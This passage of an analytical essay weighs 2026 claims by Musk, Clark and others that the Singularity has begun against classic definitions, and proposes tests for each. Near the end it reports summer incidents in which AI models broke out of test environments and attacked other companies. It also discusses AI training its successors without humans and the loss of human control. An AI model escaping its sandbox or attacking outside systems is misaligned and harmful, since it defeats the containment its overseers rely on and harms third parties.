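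Musk made the strongest claim in a post on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Replying to a joke about the proof, Musk declared that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived and welcomed everyone to the Singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he didn't say which model had reached that level and gave no specific evidence.

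This is the Singularity Institute's meaning, so the definitions of "smarter than human" apply. Good, Bostrom and the DeepMind report all require superiority in all or nearly all kinds of intellectual work. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not show that a machine was better than people at diplomacy or running a hospital, though it would be one of the great achievements in the history of mathematics. A human mathematician also took part, so the work is a better example of the partnership that Vinge and Licklider hoped for than of a superhuman machine.

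Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him complaining that we supposedly have superintelligence but no "level-5" self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

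Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis carry passengers today. The first objection is fair, but it implies that people start driving lessons with abilities that machines lack. The second doesn't answer the point about level 5, because the taxis don't go everywhere.

LeCun's reply works against Musk because Musk claimed superintelligence. It would be a poor reply to a claim that an intelligence explosion had started, because AI research mostly involves code, mathematics and experiments on computers, and a machine could become very good at it without learning to drive.

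### The feedback loop: Clark at the IMF

Clark made his claim to finance ministers and central bankers in a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun," and then, "The singularity is here" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026).

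His mechanism is a broader version of Good's loop. Better AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible. He expects science as a whole to speed up, with every scientist supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts.

He also presented a scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion in 2030. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes him as admitting that this "sounds very outlandish". Output would grow 43% in four years, or about 9.4% a year, though real growth would be lower if the $44 trillion includes inflation. The United States hasn't grown that fast over four years since the Second World War. But the scenario would still not meet Nordhaus's standard for a Singularity, which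 is growth of 20% a year, enough to take the economy to about $64 trillion by 2030.

When Clark announced that the Singularity had begun, his forecasts also put the decisive step in the future. In May he had given a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Four days before the lecture, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reported that he now thought 2027 the most likely year.

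He had moved his forecast partly because of a test called TasteVal, which measures how well models choose experiments. The researchers gave 20 models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments, a coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The researchers compared the models with the best attempts of 24 human specialists. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human benchmark with less than half the computing power and about a thirtieth of the cost.

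In TasteVal, the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results shows no such speed-up, and doubles only about every 14.6 months. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying, train a new AI, or work out how to change themselves. The test is good evidence that AI is getting better at one part of research, but it doesn't test the closed loop.

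Klainerman, writing in the same month, thinks there is a very large gap between having the components of self-improvement and having a self-sustaining loop. He compares the problem to creating life from simple chemicals, where biologists have made many of the components of a cell but nobody has got them to sustain one another. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, can improve algorithms used to train the model it runs on, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its own software and become better at rewriting it, but neither comes close to improving general intelligence without continuing human help.

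The comparison is useful but probably too strict. A cell either keeps itself alive or it doesn't, whereas companies can hand over research a little at a time. Progress might accelerate sharply even if a few people still approved every new model. Chan and colleagues' account requires that AI could keep speeding up progress without extra people or chips, and a company could meet that condition before it removed the last human from the research.

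### The claims judged by each definition

The following table judges the evidence that each speaker offered:

| | Smarter-than-human minds | Limit to prediction | Intelligence explosion | Accelerating technology | Jump in economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Not shown; in 2025 he called it close | No, he makes forecasts himself | "Larval" in 2025 | Core claim only | Promised, not observed |
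| Hassabis | No, AGI is still ahead | Not claimed | Not claimed | Core claim only | Not claimed |
| The Collisons | Not claimed | A less predictable world, but not because of greater minds | Still to come, according to Friedman | Conflicts with a start date | Figures for one company |
| Musk | At most in mathematics | Not claimed | Claimed in 2025 without evidence | Core claim only | Not claimed |
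| Clark | Not claimed | No, he makes forecasts himself | Early signs, with the loop closing in 2027 | Core claim only | A scenario below Nordhaus's threshold |

Most of the speakers can defend the core claim of accelerating change. But on that view, technology has been accelerating for as long as it has existed, so the acceleration can't have started on 1 January 2026. Kurzweil defines the Singularity itself as a billionfold expansion of intelligence, which nobody claims to have seen.

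The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that feeling you are at a critical moment is no evidence that you are, because an exponential curve gives that impression at every point. The "knee" in Kurzweil's curve misleads in the same way. Altman described this illusion in his essay to reassure people that living through the Singularity would feel manageable, but it also undermines his claim that we have passed a special point.

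Seth concludes that we'll be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. That is right for exponential growth, where the doubling time is constant. If growth is hyperbolic, the doubling time shrinks, so someone who measures it can tell an early stage from a late one. An intelligence explosion that followed this curve could be visible while it was happening, at least to the companies that hold the data.

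Bostrom also doubts that people would notice the moment. The Week quotes him comparing it to falling into a black hole and crossing the event horizon while everything seems the same as before. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he adds that current models can't keep learning, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

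Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for a boundary that nobody can see across, while Bostrom and Klainerman use it for a point of no return. Showing that we had passed such a point would require showing that governments and companies could no longer stop, even if they wanted to, and none of the speakers tries to show this. News reports often add another meaning, that humans lose control, as Report does in its account of Clark's lecture. Loss of control might follow from several of the five definitions, but none of them requires it.

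The summer's hacking incidents, in which AI models broke out of test environments and attacked other companies, fall under that extra meaning. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that they happened because the test environments were badly built, and that bank regulators and hospitals have run secure ones for years. Escaping from a badly built environment is better evidence of its flaws than of superintelligence, though it also shows that the model was able and inclined to break out.

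Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of the executives has defined the word. That is true of Altman and Musk, but Hassabis and Stripe both said what they meant. Crowcroft thinks the companies are talking nonsense to keep the hype going. Several of them do have a financial interest in the claim, because they are raising money or preparing to sell shares. But not everyone with a commercial interest in AI supports the claim. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who sells chips to most of the industry, has dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up".

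### What would settle the question

A test for smarter-than-human minds has to be broad and include learning. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten tasks for AGI, including an Oscar-worthy screenplay, a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and a discovery worth a Nobel Prize. A stricter test would put an AI into a hundred different professions for a year, alongside the best people in each, and compare them at the start and end of the year. This would reveal an AI that doesn't learn on the job. The judges would have to decide beforehand whether driving counts as an intellectual task, or LeCun and Musk would still disagree about the result.

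An AI training its successor with no human involved, as Clark describes, would be a clear milestone for the intelligence explosion, but the gains would also have to continue across generations. A company could test this by training at least three generations this way, using the same chips each time. Gains of 20% in each generation would support Good, while gains of 20%, 10% and 5% would support Thorstad. The company would have to choose its measure in advance, since TasteVal shows that one test can produce both a three-month and a 14.6-month doubling time.

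A forecasting tournament could test Vinge's limit. Every year, forecasters would give probabilities for hundreds of yes-or-no questions without help from AI. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some questions would be about which inventions come next, and others about broad outcomes, such as whether laboratories run by AI outperform those run by people. If scores on the first group gradually rose to 0.25 as AI took over more decisions, while scores on the second stayed low, the weak version of Vinge's claim would be right. If both rose, the strong version would start to look plausible.

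Testing Kurzweil's version requires only data on the price of computing. For $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by 2045, the amount it buys must double every six or seven months from 2025 onwards. By his figures, it has recently doubled every 16 or 17 months. If the doubling time hasn't fallen well below a year by the early 2030s, the 2045 date is almost certainly wrong.

Economic growth is the easiest to follow, because governments publish the figures every quarter. Everyone would notice if growth reached Nordhaus's threshold, and Clark's scenario can be checked earlier. If the US economy grew by 3% a year until 2028, it would then have to grow by 16% a year to reach $44 trillion by 2030.
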